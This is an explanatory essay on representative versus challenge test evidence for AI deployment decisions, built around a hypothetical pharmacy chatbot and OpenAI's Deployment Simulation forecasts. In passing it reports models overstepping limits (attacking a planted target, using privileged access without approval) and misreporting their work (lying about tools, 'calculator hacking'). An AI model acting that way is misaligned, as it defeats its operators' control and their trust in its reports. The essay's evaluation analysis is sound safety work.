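# Representative and challenge evidence in deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy

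## Two kinds of test evidence and what each can show

People deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy rely mostly on test results. Testers give the system a set of cases and report the percentage it fails, but what that percentage means depends on how they chose the cases. If the cases match the mix the system will meet in use, the percentage estimates how often it will fail once people rely on it. If the testers chose cases likely to make the system fail, the percentage doesn't estimate that, though the failures they found may matter more than anything found in the first kind of test.

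A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. An answer counts as a failure if a pharmacist would judge it unsafe. Customers send 100,000 questions a month, and about 1,000 of them are hard, such as those about a possible overdose, five medicines taken together, or a dose for an infant. The assistant fails on 20 of those 1,000, or 2%. It fails on 80 of the other 99,000, which are mostly about ordinary doses, side effects and refills. Its overall failure rate is therefore 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Two testers could correctly report different failure rates for this same assistant, near 2% if they use only hard questions and near 0.1% if they sample at random from the month's traffic.

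The *deployment population* is all the cases the system will meet in its named use, each counted as often as it will occur. A named use is a stated task, for stated users, under stated conditions and permissions. The *failure rate* is the share of the deployment population on which the system fails in a defined way, here 0.1%. *Representative evidence* means results on cases that testers drew to mirror the conditions of intended use. *Challenge evidence* means results on cases that testers chose because their rare, severe, hostile or faulty conditions are likely to expose failure.

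*Enrichment* means including a kind of case in a test more often than it occurs in use. A test made up entirely of hard questions is the extreme form. In a milder form, the pharmacy's testers might combine 500 hard questions with 500 of the rest. They should expect about ten failures, nearly all from the hard half, for an overall rate of roughly 1%. That rate describes the testers' own mixture, not the hard questions alone or the pharmacy's traffic. Only someone who knows the share of hard questions in the traffic can use the results to estimate the failure rate in use.

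Published results for real systems show the same gap, often a wider one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the model, gives separate results for "Challenging Prompts" and "Representative Prompts". OpenAI built the challenging conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, so about 18% of its replies broke the policy. For the representative set, OpenAI took recent user conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the same policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

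No standard factor converts a failure rate on challenging cases into a failure rate on ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model of that family failed on about 5.2% of the challenging cases for sexual content and on about 0.07% of simulated ordinary traffic, a ratio of about 75. OpenAI changed its simulation method between the two cards, which may account for some of the difference. But the ratio would vary anyway, because it depends on how hard the testers made the challenging cases.

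### What each kind can and cannot establish

Representative evidence can be used to estimate how often something happens, with a margin of error, but it can easily miss rare cases. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant confuses one brand name with a much stronger medicine, and a customer asks about that brand once in every 100,000 questions. A random sample of 10,000 questions will miss the error about 90% of the time (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). The pharmacy could run that test, find nothing wrong, release the assistant, and then give a customer dangerous advice about once a month.

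A single overall rate also treats all failures alike. An answer that leads to an upset stomach counts the same as one that leads to a death. Testers can count severe failures separately, but these are usually rare, so the sample is again too small.

Challenge evidence is strong here, because a tester who suspects the brand-name confusion can type in the question and find out in a minute. One unsafe answer proves that the failure is possible, without any sampling theory, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. The failure might occur daily or practically never, and many software faults are of the second kind. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

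A system that behaves well on very hard tests can still overstep its permissions in ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI set its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the test infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet when OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, the model sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI notes that the hacking exercise involved two planted services, and that a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

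### Operational and debug testing

Software engineers were already making this distinction in the 1990s, well before today's chatbots. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the two practices *operational testing* and *debug testing*. An operational tester runs the program on inputs with the same statistical distribution as those it will receive in use, and observes whether it fails. A debug tester deliberately tries to make it fail, for instance by entering values at the edge of what the program accepts or by overloading it.

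Their definitions are precise enough to show why the two percentages come apart. Let *Q(t)* be the probability that a given input *t* comes up in use. The full list of these probabilities, which add up to 1, is the *operational profile*. Let *f(t)* be 1 if the program fails on *t* and 0 if it succeeds. Then

failure rate = Σ *Q(t)* · *f(t)*,

with the sum running over every possible input. A debug tester picks inputs with some other set of probabilities, *V(t)*, which leans towards the inputs under suspicion. The chance that one such test fails, which Frankl and colleagues call the detection rate, is

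detection rate = Σ *V(t)* · *f(t)*.

The program is the same in both lines, so *f* is the same. Only the weights differ. For the pharmacy, *Q* spreads over all the month's questions and gives 0.1%, while *V* sits entirely on the hard ones and gives 2%. An ideal debug tester would never waste a test on an input that works, so every single test would fail, and this would be so even for a program that fails once in a million uses. Hence the warning in the 1998 paper that a result from any selection other than the operational profile "bears no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. (The paper assumes a program that always gives the same result for the same input. A language model may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. In that case *f(t)* becomes the probability of failing on *t*, and the sums work as before.)

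Frankl and colleagues' two kinds of testing correspond closely but not exactly to representative and challenge evidence. They classify testing by whether its purpose is to assess a program or improve it, but they call the names arbitrary and note that most techniques serve both purposes to some degree. Their debug testing also includes methods that aim to exercise every part of a program, not just the parts suspected of having faults. They weigh a fault only by how often it causes failure, whereas harm is one of the main reasons for choosing a challenge case. Most of the paper addresses a different question, which kind of testing leaves a program more reliable after repairs, and the answer depends on the circumstances.

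Developers of self-driving cars have rediscovered the same two kinds of test under other names. In mile-based testing, a car drives a long distance, on the road or in simulation, and engineers count what goes wrong. In scenario-based testing, they stage dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues trace this distinction back to the older software terms and say the key difference is whether testers sample their cases from the operational profile. They also point out that a driven mile is a series of scenarios in random order. A child running out from behind a parked van can therefore appear in either kind of test.

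### The FDA's three study designs

The clearest official statement of the distinction comes from medicine, in the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices, and this guidance (which is not binding) covers software that marks places on a radiology image where a clinician should look for something abnormal. The studies test the clinician and the software together. The FDA describes three designs:

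- A *field test* evaluates the device in actual clinical conditions, for example in a randomised trial.
- An *enriched retrospective study* has clinicians read images from past patients, with more diseased cases among them than a clinic would see.
- A *stress test* is also retrospective, but researchers enrich it with cases that are more challenging than those of routine practice and "still fall within the device's intended use population".

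The field test gives representative evidence if its patients and clinicians resemble those the device will serve, but it is expensive. If 5 patients in 1,000 have the disease, researchers must enrol about 20,000 people to include 100 who have it. In the enriched study, they take those 100 cases from the archive, and the FDA accepts this design as a possible surrogate for the field test. This kind of enrichment makes disease more common in the study without making it harder to spot, since the diseased cases can be typical. Only the stress test deliberately selects difficult cases, so only it is challenge evidence in the full sense. The FDA encourages stress tests where they suit the device, but warns that either form of enrichment can change the measured accuracy.

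One of the two restrictions in the guidance that also apply to other systems is the limit to intended use. If a tool for adult chest X-rays fails on an infant's X-ray, that doesn't show it is unfit for adults. This limit is easier to apply in a hospital, where staff control what reaches the device, than on a website. The pharmacy may intend its assistant for questions about human medicines, but people will also ask about medicines for their dogs. If the chat box accepts those questions, they are part of the deployment population.

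The other restriction concerns how researchers choose hard cases. The FDA accepts adding small polyps to a test of a general polyp detector, because small polyps are hard for clinicians, but it advises against choosing cases by how the device itself performed on them. Language model developers routinely do something close to this when they build hard test sets from their earlier models' failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it biases comparisons against those models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on a fixed set of attack prompts partly because the prompts came from an effort to break earlier models.

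### How testers chose the cases, and how hard the cases are

The words "representative" and "challenge" describe how test cases are selected. Challenge cases are often harder than representative ones, but they need not be.

In a pilot study, the US standards institute NIST (2025) had people try out chatbots under two sets of instructions. Field testers of a meal planner were asked to plan a meal around their own dietary needs, while red teamers, who attack a system on purpose, were asked to make it produce recipes with forbidden ingredients. NIST also gave the planner a fixed list of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, such as meals for a vegetarian, for a guest with coeliac disease, or for under $50. One application's risk score, based on annotators' labels, was 3.56 out of 10 in field testing, 3.74 in red teaming and 6.30 on the fixed prompts. Eight prompts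 and one application are weak evidence about meal planners, but they show that an attack is not always the hardest test a system faces.

The same case can belong to both kinds of test set. Suppose a parent writes to the pharmacy that a toddler has swallowed some iron tablets, perhaps four, perhaps ten. If testers draw that message at random from the traffic, it is representative evidence, and a bad answer counts as one failure among the thousands of questions drawn. If a pharmacist writes the identical message for a set of overdose questions, it is challenge evidence, and a bad answer doesn't help estimate how often the system fails. In both tests, a bad answer proves that the failure can happen, and the danger to the child is the same.

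Labels in published reports therefore need careful reading. OpenAI describes its hard set as conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". That may well be accurate, but challenging examples are a small part of what users send, and OpenAI says that the set's error rates do not reflect average traffic.

Many test sets fit neither description. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 7.0% of them used purely random sampling and 17.5% purely targeted sampling, while 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the cases that are easiest to get. Even the random 7.0% may not help a particular buyer, since a random draw from a bank of exam questions is a fair sample only of exam questions. If the pharmacy's supplier offers a high score on a pharmacists' licensing exam, that is some evidence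 of the assistant's knowledge, but nobody chose those questions to make the assistant fail, and hardly any customer will send one.

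## Stating the use, the people it serves and the failures that matter

Someone has to write down who the pharmacy's customers are and what they are likely to want before anyone can judge whether a set of exam questions resembles what they ask. The possible failures need to be written down too, because an overall failure rate counts an upset stomach the same as a death. The managers have to decide which failures matter, and how many they will accept, before they see any results.

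They also have to describe the whole product, not just the language model inside it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) shows how the same weakness can cause different failures in different systems. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a shop's chatbot built on such a model may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may issue the wrong refund. The institute therefore advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory.

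For the pharmacy, a written statement of the named use might look like this:

| Item | The pharmacy's entry | A change that calls for new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about people's medicines, looking up doses in a drug database | Suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms |
| Users | Adults asking for themselves or for someone in their care | Nurses using it on a hospital ward |
| Language | English | Spanish |
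| Input | Typed text | Photographs of pill packets |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the drug database and the signed-in customer's own record; changes neither | Ordering refills |
| Exclusions | Medicines for animals, which it declines to discuss | The chain starts selling pet medicines |
| Human who takes over | A duty pharmacist, at any hour | No pharmacist between midnight and six |
| Volume | 100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them high-risk | A drug recall triples the high-risk share |

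A conversation is *high-risk* if the customer asks about an overdose (including a dose that may be too large for a child) or about a dangerous combination of medicines.

The changes in the right-hand column weaken the earlier evidence in different ways. If the pharmacy adds Spanish, the English results still hold for English speakers, but they don't show how the assistant will answer Spanish speakers. If the assistant is allowed to order refills, it could order the wrong medicine, a failure the first testers had no reason to look for. If the pharmacist goes home at midnight, the assistant's replies may not change, but a worried parent who would once have reached a professional within a minute now has to wait until morning.

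A drug recall can make an overall failure rate out of date even if the software hasn't changed, because it can raise the share of hard questions while the failure rate for each kind of question stays the same. In the figures used earlier, 2% of answers to the hard questions were unsafe, as were 80 of the 99,000 answers to the rest. If the hard share rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of unsafe answers rises from 100 a month to about 138.

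Exclusions also need evidence. Customers will ask about their dogs even if the document excludes such questions, so testers have to check that the assistant declines to answer them.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars have a standard name for a statement of this kind, the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the set of conditions in which they designed a driving system to operate. The industry definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. An engineer might specify dry streets in one city, in daylight, with no level crossings.

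An ODD is useful because it ties a claim of safety to a place and a set of conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft of the United Nations rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to define the ODD, show that they have validated the system for it, and keep monitoring the system on the road. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

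The method also works outside driving. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, describes a system that looks for faulty welds in photographs. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and out of position by up to 5 millimetres. The paper recommends ODDs for every application of AI.

The limits of a pharmacy chatbot's permitted use may be hard to define. A factory can measure a photograph's brightness and reject it if it falls outside the set range, but no instrument measures how far a conversation has drifted from its permitted subject. A customer may start by asking about ibuprofen for her own back and end by asking about ibuprofen for her dog. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* attributes the difficulty of evaluating general-purpose models to the lack of operational design domains (ODDs),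 since these models have too many possible applications to assess. Restricting the model to a pharmacy removes most of those applications, but the boundary still needs worked examples, such as a question about herbal supplements or one about alcohol that doesn't mention a medicine.

An ODD also leaves out how often each condition occurs, which is needed to estimate a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile without the probabilities. Two cities may both fall within a car's ODD even though it rains one day in ten in the first and every other day in the second. If the car drives worse in the rain, its failure rate will differ between them. The pharmacy's statement therefore includes the volume and the share of high-risk conversations as well as the boundaries.

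### Units, severity and tolerances

People often quote a failure rate without saying what it is a percentage of. The pharmacy could measure failures per reply, per conversation or per customer. Suppose each conversation deals with one question but takes an average of four replies, so that 100,000 conversations a month contain 400,000 replies. If 0.05% of the replies contain a serious error, there are 200 bad replies a month. If each is in a different conversation, 0.2% of conversations are affected. A manager who thought the 0.05% referred to conversations would expect 50 bad conversations a month instead of 200.

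*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) identifies this ambiguity in a published safety report. For Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, 1,640 in all. The report gave four cases in which a response was worse than a standard refusal. Those four cases were prompts, so the rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or about 1.2%. Users receive responses, however, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were bad. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

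In driving, engineers can count failures per mile, per trip or per scenario. Zhao and colleagues warn that this choice involves assumptions. The simplest per-mile calculation assumes that every mile is equally dangerous and unaffected by the others, which a software update or a change of surroundings can make false. "Failure" may also mean a death, a crash, a near miss or a moment when the human driver took over, so a company could correctly report a low rate of deaths and a high rate of takeovers.

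The pharmacy chooses the conversation as its unit, because a customer acts on the advice as a whole. An alarming reply may not be an error if the assistant corrects it two messages later, before the customer has done anything. The pharmacy can also count customers as a separate check, to see whether the same few people, perhaps those who take the most medicines, are getting most of the bad advice.

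The pharmacy also has to grade errors by severity. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, helps define the most severe grade. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a *serious incident* includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. That definition covers harm that has already happened, but testers have to grade answers that no customer has acted on. So the pharmacy defines a *serious error* as a conversation whose advice, if the customer followed it, could plausibly cause death, a hospital stay or lasting injury. For example, telling a parent that ten iron tablets won't hurt a toddler is a serious error, while telling an adult to take a tablet with food, when an empty stomach would be slightly better, is a minor one.

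The definition also has to cover silence and delay. An assistant that answers an overdose question with polite general remarks and never brings in the pharmacist has made a serious error without stating anything false. The pharmacy also has to track needless handovers, because an assistant that handed every conversation to the pharmacist would make almost no errors but would be useless.

The managers decide to tolerate at most 50 serious errors a month, or 1 in 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations. If the assistant got 5% of the high-risk conversations seriously wrong, those errors alone would reach the limit. Because the managers fixed a number of errors, the permitted rate falls as traffic grows. If traffic doubles, the old test results remain a fair estimate of the failure rate, but the assistant now has to meet a limit of 1 in 4,000.

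When there is no obvious absolute limit, Singapore AISI recommends comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same work. The pharmacy might find that its own staff make about 50 serious errors per 100,000 calls when answering the same mix of questions by telephone. That rate would be a defensible starting point, though it may seem high and some customers may reasonably expect a machine to do better than a pharmacist.

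The managers set no monthly allowance for disclosing one customer's record to another. The assistant can read customers' records, and if it makes such a disclosure in any test, the pharmacy will not release it until engineers have fixed the fault and testers have checked for it again. This requirement is a *release gate*, a condition the assistant must meet however well it does on other tests.

All of this has to be settled in advance because the definitions are easy to change afterwards. Suppose the tests point to 60 serious errors a month, and the launch is in a week. Someone will suggest that ten of them were not that serious, and may be right about a few. Kaur recommends recording the categories of harm, the sampling plan and the decision criteria beforehand, so that outsiders can see whether anyone changed them.

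### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

A tolerance sets how good the assistant must be, but the pharmacy must also decide how sure it needs to be that the assistant meets it. A fixed convention such as 95% confidence requires the same level of confidence for a film recommender as for a source of overdose advice. Kaur instead derives the required level from how bad it would be to release an unsafe system and how bad it would be to hold back an acceptable one.

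Let *L* be the *loss ratio*, the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the system brings a loss only if it is unsafe, and delaying it brings a loss only if it is acceptable. The pharmacy should therefore release the assistant when

P(unsafe | result) × cost of wrong release ≤ P(acceptable | result) × cost of needless delay,

where "| result" means "given the test result". Rearranging gives

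P(unsafe | result) / P(acceptable | result) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left-hand side is the odds that the system is unsafe, after the test. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before the test, *O*₀, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* Λ, which is the probability of getting this result from an unsafe system divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. So the condition becomes

Λ ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

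The right-hand side is Kaur's threshold, which is 1 divided by the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds. A smaller threshold means that stronger evidence is needed. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers the loss from an unsafe release to be 100 times the loss from a delay and starts from even odds (*O*₀ = 1). The threshold is then 0.01, so the test result must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one. If the loss from an unsafe release were 1,000 times the loss from a delay, the threshold would fall to 0.001.

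To apply this, the pharmacy needs to specify how often an unsafe assistant makes serious errors. It might compare an assistant that makes 100 a month with one that makes 50. For those two rates, Kaur calculates that 520 tests without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is very weak evidence when the threshold is 0.01. Sampling theory can determine how many tests would be enough. The comparison is a simplification, since an assistant that made 60 serious errors a month would exceed the tolerance but match neither rate.

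The prior odds are the weak point. A developer confident enough to put them at 1 to 100, with the same loss ratio of 100, gets a threshold of 1 and needs no test. The mathematics is correct, but the person with the most to gain from a release shouldn't choose the prior. The loss ratio is also harder to estimate than it looks, because delay can hurt customers too. If the telephone line is always busy, some people will guess at a dose while the pharmacy waits for better evidence.

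### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require providers of *high-risk* AI systems to make many of these decisions. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The Act starts from the *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's sales material counts towards this, as do its instructions and technical documents. A supplier that advertised the assistant with "ask it anything about your family's health" would struggle to argue later that it was meant only for questions about doses.

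The risk-management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so a system with an acceptable overall risk still fails if the risk from any one hazard is unacceptable. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify who judges it.

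The data rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page cover both training and test data. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, have suitable statistical properties for the people concerned, and take account of the setting in which the system will be used. Under the rules on the Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must also declare the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, and make the system resilient to faults and attacks. Together, these articles give providers reason to collect both representative and challenge evidence.

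None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment, were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies to oversee compliance. If the authorities classed the pharmacy's assistant as a high-risk medical device, the 2028 date would apply.

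## Sampling the conditions the system will meet

Once the managers have written down who will use the pharmacy's assistant and for what, the testers need conversations that match that description, with each kind about as common as it will be among real customers.

Suppose the chain's staff already answer typed questions through a chat window on the website. The log of those chats is the obvious source to sample, but the testers first need to find out what it omits. The window closes at ten in the evening, so the log has no questions from parents who found an open bottle at midnight. It also omits customers who gave up waiting or who telephoned because they were frightened. Some people will also ask a machine things they would never type to a pharmacist they might meet in person. A bigger log of the same kind would have the same gaps. To find them, the testers can compare the log with the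 hours and subjects of telephone calls, then go through the statement of the named use line by line.

### From a log to a test sample

The simplest method is to number the month's conversations and let a random-number generator pick 3,000. Every conversation then has the same chance of selection, which wouldn't be true if the testers took the latest 3,000 or the ones staff had saved. But only 1% of conversations are high-risk, so the sample will contain about 30, give or take ten. If the assistant answers 2% of high-risk questions unsafely, as in the earlier figures, there is a 55% chance that all 30 answers will be safe (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). The testers would learn a fair amount about refills and side effects but almost nothing about overdoses. They would have to grade about 50,000 conversations to get 500 high-risk ones this way.

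*Stratified* sampling requires less grading. Testers divide the deployment population into defined parts, called *strata*, and sample each one separately. The pharmacy's testers could draw 500 conversations at random from the 1,000 high-risk ones and 2,500 from the other 99,000. They would still grade 3,000 in all, but they should now expect about ten unsafe answers to high-risk questions instead of fewer than one. To calculate an overall rate, they have to weight each stratum's rate by its share of real traffic.

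Testers have to sort the 100,000 conversations into strata before the draw, but they can't read them all. If they use a keyword search that finds 900 of the 1,000 high-risk conversations, the other 100 stay in the large stratum, where the testers will draw two or three of them. The overall estimate is still sound, because every conversation belongs to exactly one stratum and has a known chance of selection. But the search will tend to miss strangely worded messages, such as one about a boy who ate the red sweets in his grandmother's bag. The assistant may be most likely to fail on those, so any high-risk conversation drawn from the large stratum deserves a close look.

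The testers should draw whole conversations, because the pharmacy measures its failure rate per conversation. If they drew single replies, a conversation with twelve replies would be three times as likely to enter the sample as one with four, and the sample would contain too many long, complicated conversations. Replies in the same conversation also tend to fail together. An assistant that confuses micrograms with milligrams in its second reply will probably repeat the mistake in its third, so 3,000 replies from 750 conversations contain less information than 3,000 replies from 3,000 conversations.

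Medical researchers have the same problem with patients. Ten scans of one person's lungs are not ten independent tests. If developers tune their software on five of those scans, the other five are no longer a fair test, because they show the same lungs. The pharmacy should likewise put all of one customer's conversations in either the developers' material or the test.

The testers also have to decide how to grade answers before they see any. They need a written rule with examples for each level of severity, and pharmacists who grade without knowing which version of the assistant wrote the answer. If there are thousands of conversations, the pharmacy may use a language model as a first grader, and then even a small error rate matters. Suppose 50 conversations in 100,000 contain a serious error, and the grader flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound ones. It will flag about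 550 conversations, of which about 500 are sound, so the raw count would make the failure rate look eleven times as high as it is. A pharmacist can clear the false alarms by reading every flagged conversation. Finding errors the grader missed takes longer, because someone has to read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

Finally, the developers mustn't see the sample. If they do, they will fix the failures in it, and the assistant will then do better on those 3,000 conversations than on the other 97,000. A chain that receives 100,000 new conversations a month can avoid this by giving the developers the old sample to work with and drawing a new one after they have finished.

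### Other sources of cases

If the chat log is poor, or nobody kept one, the assistant can draft a reply to each live question while staff answer the customers. This tests it on real, current questions, and a bad draft hurts nobody because no customer sees it. But the customer's next message responds to the pharmacist's reply, not to the draft. If the assistant would have asked for a child's weight and the pharmacist didn't, the rest of the conversation doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the assistant.

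A pilot solves that problem by letting some customers use the assistant, but it exposes them to the assistant's mistakes. A pilot with 2% of the traffic would give 2,000 conversations in a month, about 20 of them high-risk. If the customers are volunteers, they may be younger and more used to chatbots than the people who take five medicines. The chain could have a pharmacist approve each reply before it goes out, but the testers would then need to keep the unedited drafts to measure the assistant's performance separately from the pharmacist's.

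A chain that has never offered a chat service could take questions from public health forums. But people write differently on forums, often at length and after the urgent moment has passed.

Testers can also simulate the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that could run 100 simulated conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes. It caught failed attempts to use tools, and a server set up without the component that reads the agent's tool requests. But the engineers replaced every tool that changes a record with a stand-in that returned invented responses, so they could not test the real tools' delays or side effects. Simulated customers also can't establish how often real ones will ask each kind of question, because someone has to write their profiles. The engineers used the simulation to reject bad versions early and based decisions to deploy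 on results with live customers.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A company that is replacing one AI model with another has the best source of all, which is the conversations people had with the old model. OpenAI used them in a method that it announced in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The technical account comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

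1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate, the model that OpenAI is considering for release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
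4. The researchers freeze a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. Another model applies them to the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's "Representative Prompts" figures for GPT-5.5, described earlier, came from this kind of replay.

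The fifth step is unusual because developers often publish test results before a release but rarely state them as forecasts and then report how far off they were. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and worked out what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as harassment or sexual content, and most of the other nine concern dishonest conduct, such as claiming to be working in the background when it isn't.

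Their sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's staff, software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. A conversation in which someone uploads a contract and asks whether to sign it is therefore missing from both the forecast and the check. Because the researchers sampled messages instead of whole conversations, long chats were also more likely to enter the sample than short ones.

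The candidate also writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a person would respond to it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. Simulating more turns may help more for a pharmacy assistant, which can miss that the patient is a toddler if it doesn't ask the right second question.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what a good forecast proves. If the graders miss a certain kind of lie, both the forecast and the observed rate will be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

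### The comparison with Challenging Prompts

Before a release, OpenAI usually tested a model on its Challenging Prompts, a hard set built from earlier models' failures. Williams and colleagues compared this test with Deployment Simulation on nine categories of forbidden content across three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate of forbidden content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

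Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time. Yet between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Without those three cases, the score would have been 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the Challenging Prompts, which is a much weaker result. Counting them is still defensible, because the prompts could not detect a more than fivefold rise.

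In the other 14 cases, the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. The simulation was right in 8 of these and the Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

The Challenging Prompts were even worse at predicting actual rates in some categories. For each category, the researchers converted scores on these hard prompts into rates in real use by fitting a line through the results of the three previous models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A new model can learn to handle every case its predecessors failed and still fail on others outside the set.

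Across all three releases and all 20 categories, half of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, according to OpenAI. For an observed rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast between about 6.7 and 15. The forecasts and the observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but fabricating facts is always far more common than praising extremists, and any forecast that took this into account would correlate well.

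### Where the forecasts went wrong

The more demanding comparison is with a forecast that needs no simulation at all, namely that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did not beat this "no change" forecast overall. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Some of the individual results, per 100,000 replies, were:

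| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

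The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real results. If the graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. A forecast close to zero for something that then happens often gets a heavy penalty. Common behaviours also affect the average more than rare ones, so a few categories decided the outcome. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten "no change". Without lying about tools, it would have lost by a wider margin.

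Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, where forecasts matter more. Measured simply by how many times too high or too low each forecast was, it beat a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large change still has to decide whether to believe it.

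The simulation's forecast was badly wrong for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The forecast was a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been much more accurate. The method did have some success in detecting the behaviour, however. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release. OpenAI could have known about the problem before releasing GPT-5.1 if the audit had existed then.

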